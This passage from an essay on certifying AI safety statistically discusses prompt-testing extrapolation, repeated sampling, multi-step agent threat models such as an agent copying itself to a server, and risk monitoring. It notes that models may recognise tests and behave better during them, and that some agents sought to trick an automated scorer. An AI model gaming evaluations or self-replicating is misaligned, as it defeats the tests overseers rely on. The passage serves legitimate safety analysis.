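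Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment with freely written answers, the forecasts were right three times out of four about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. Forecasts of power-seeking and similar behaviour were also fairly accurate, but those tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it has real tools.

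The method gets more information from a small test than the 3/n rule because it uses prompts that came close to failing. Its results support forecasts for behaviour that about one prompt in 100,000 triggers. Jones and colleagues think it could extend to billions of prompts with only slightly more extrapolation. That is optimistic, since extrapolating from 1,000 prompts to a billion spans six orders of magnitude and they tested at most three.

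In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) collected 100 answers from each model to each of 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, using the setting with the least randomness. Google's Gemma 3N E4B failed in 19.5% of answers and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B in 7.8%, though both had scored almost perfectly when he sampled each prompt only three times.

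The failure counts depend heavily on how failure is defined. Counting only harmful answers, and not gibberish or unclear refusals, lowers them to about 5,400 and 1,300. Broadwater attributes the contrast with the earlier scores to deeper sampling, but that can't be the whole explanation. Sampling more answers to the same prompts makes an average more stable but doesn't push it in one direction, and Gemma's larger sample corresponds to a score of about 0.88, well below the 0.978 it got from three answers.

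Common failures are easy to measure. For rare ones, 9,000 independent answers without a failure would support an upper limit of about 1 in 3,000 on the failure rate. But if the prompt determines whether the model fails, 100 answers to the same prompt provide little more information than one. If the 9,000 answers came from 90 prompts with 100 answers each, the effective sample would be about 90, and the limit would be about 1 in 30.

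### Certifying a task with several steps

A dangerous task for an agent usually has several steps, such as obtaining a server, copying itself there and earning money to pay for it. Evaluators often start the agent at each step separately, because it may never reach the later ones on its own. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what a record with no successes shows about an agent that can keep trying.

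In a 2024 evaluation, two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four steps. A reanalysis pooled those 40 failures, assuming all steps are equally hard, and found with 97.5% confidence that the success rate per step is at most about 8.8%. At that rate, the chance of passing all four in a row is 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000.

The number of attempts the agent can make before its chance of finishing the task exceeds 1% depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the start, the record supports a limit of 169 attempts at single steps, or 185 with a more exact computer calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports a limit of only ten.

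The same method can certify much lower failure rates. With four steps and a full reset after each failure, about 1,200 clean runs would be enough to certify a risk of 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, or an average of 10⁻¹⁰ per attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the evaluator needs about 16 million runs.

The figure of 10⁻¹⁰ comes from multiplying probabilities, as in aviation, and has the same weakness. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that an agent in real use is never more likely to pass a step than it was in the test, whatever has happened so far. The test can't confirm this. If a leaked password makes both steps of a task easy in one campaign out of 100, the agent finishes 1% of campaigns, whereas multiplying the 1% pass rates for the two steps gives 0.01%. If the steps could depend on each other to any degree, the 40 failures only put an upper limit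 of about 9% on the chance of passing all four in a row. The agent might also skip a step or find another route.

| Work | Evidence | What it can support | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jones and colleagues | Estimated probabilities for 100 to 1,000 prompts | Forecasts for the worst of about 100,000 prompts, often within a factor of ten | Users send the same kinds of prompts as the testers |
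| Broadwater | 9,000 answers per model to 90 prompts | A limit between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 30 per answer, if none fail | The lower limit requires independent answers |
| Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues | 40 failed runs | At most a 1% chance of success in 10 to 185 attempts | Agents do no better in use than in the test |

None of this comes close to the example limits of 4 × 10⁻¹² per agent-hour or 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per agent decision.

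### What breaks the extrapolation

Users may do things that the testers never tried. If one deployed prompt in 1,000 belongs to a new kind of task on which the model fails 1% of the time, those tasks alone cause one failure per 100,000 prompts. A test that leaves them out would never find these failures, however long it ran. Jones and colleagues did not study such changes in use. They suggest building tests from past use, which is sensible for ordinary customers but less so for attackers, who change their methods when the old ones fail.

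When trials are correlated, total operating hours overstate the evidence. A year of operation by 30,000 agents provides 263 million hours of evidence about independent failures, but only one trial for a flaw that would strike every copy in the same year.

An AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. There is no reason to expect this of flight software, but software in cars has done it. In 2015 American regulators revealed that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed this.

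AI agents can take a test into account without being programmed to. Many of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of them, then only 1% of the clean results count as evidence. After n tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 300/n instead of 3/n. In practice nobody knows what percentage of tests a model recognises, so nobody can correct for it. Testers can make their tests more realistic or sample real conversations, but real conversations are available only after release.

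### Can monitoring and risk assessment fill the gap?

People who favour setting targets anyway can reply that a regulator could make good decisions without proof of 10⁻¹², as long as it knows which dangers are largest and whether any is clearly too large. This reply is strong, and nuclear power offers some support for it. Lochbaum quotes Robert Bernero of the NRC, who said in 1983 that the industry had concentrated on using risk analysis to meet safety goals and in doing so had neglected using it to manage plants, a use that had anticipated an accident like Three Mile Island.

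Probabilistic risk assessment for AI is meant to provide this kind of ranking. Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a method in which assessors systematically examine a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to find possible hazards. They trace how each hazard could lead to harm in society, place its likelihood and severity in broad bands, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each judgement. Someone who disagrees can then challenge a particular step. The bands also convey uncertainty better than a single number, which the National Academies criticized the FAA for using in its fleet risk calculation.

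Ranking is easier than estimating a total because some errors affect every item equally. If an analyst is ten times too optimistic about everything, the order does not change. But Callaway and Wolf Creek show that ranking works poorly when different analysts assess different systems, so a regulator should be cautious about comparing two companies' own figures.

It is also hard to tell which of two risks is larger when they are close. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose which of two AI models would find the more dangerous prompt for the same cost. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often correct. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, they chose correctly 79% of the time.

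Incident monitoring can measure the rate of events that happen often. In the earlier example of agents that misuse a password once in 10,000 hours, a fleet of 30,000 would produce about 100 cases in 33 hours, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. The chance that one such case leads to a catastrophe is harder to estimate. If experts put it between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, the estimated catastrophe rate is uncertain by the same factor of 100, however accurately the company counts the cases of misuse.

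The whole analysis may also be wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses claiming the very low accident probabilities that regulators require "are so often wrong", and does not attribute this to bad intent. Even a small chance of a mistake can add more to the expected rate than the calculated rate does. If an analysis gives 10⁻⁹ per hour but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a mistake that makes the true rate 10⁻⁵, the expected rate is about 10⁻⁸. Refining the calculation to 10⁻¹² would hardly change this, but an independent review that halved the chance of a mistake would nearly halve the expected rate.

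Monitoring can set an upper bound on the rate of catastrophes without expert judgement about how accidents happen. If 30,000 agents worked for a year without causing a catastrophe, the rate of independent catastrophes would be below about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per agent-hour, with 95% confidence. This would rule out a very dangerous system, but the bound is still 3,000 times the example limit. With no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe in the next 263,000 agent-hours, which the same fleet would complete in less than nine hours.
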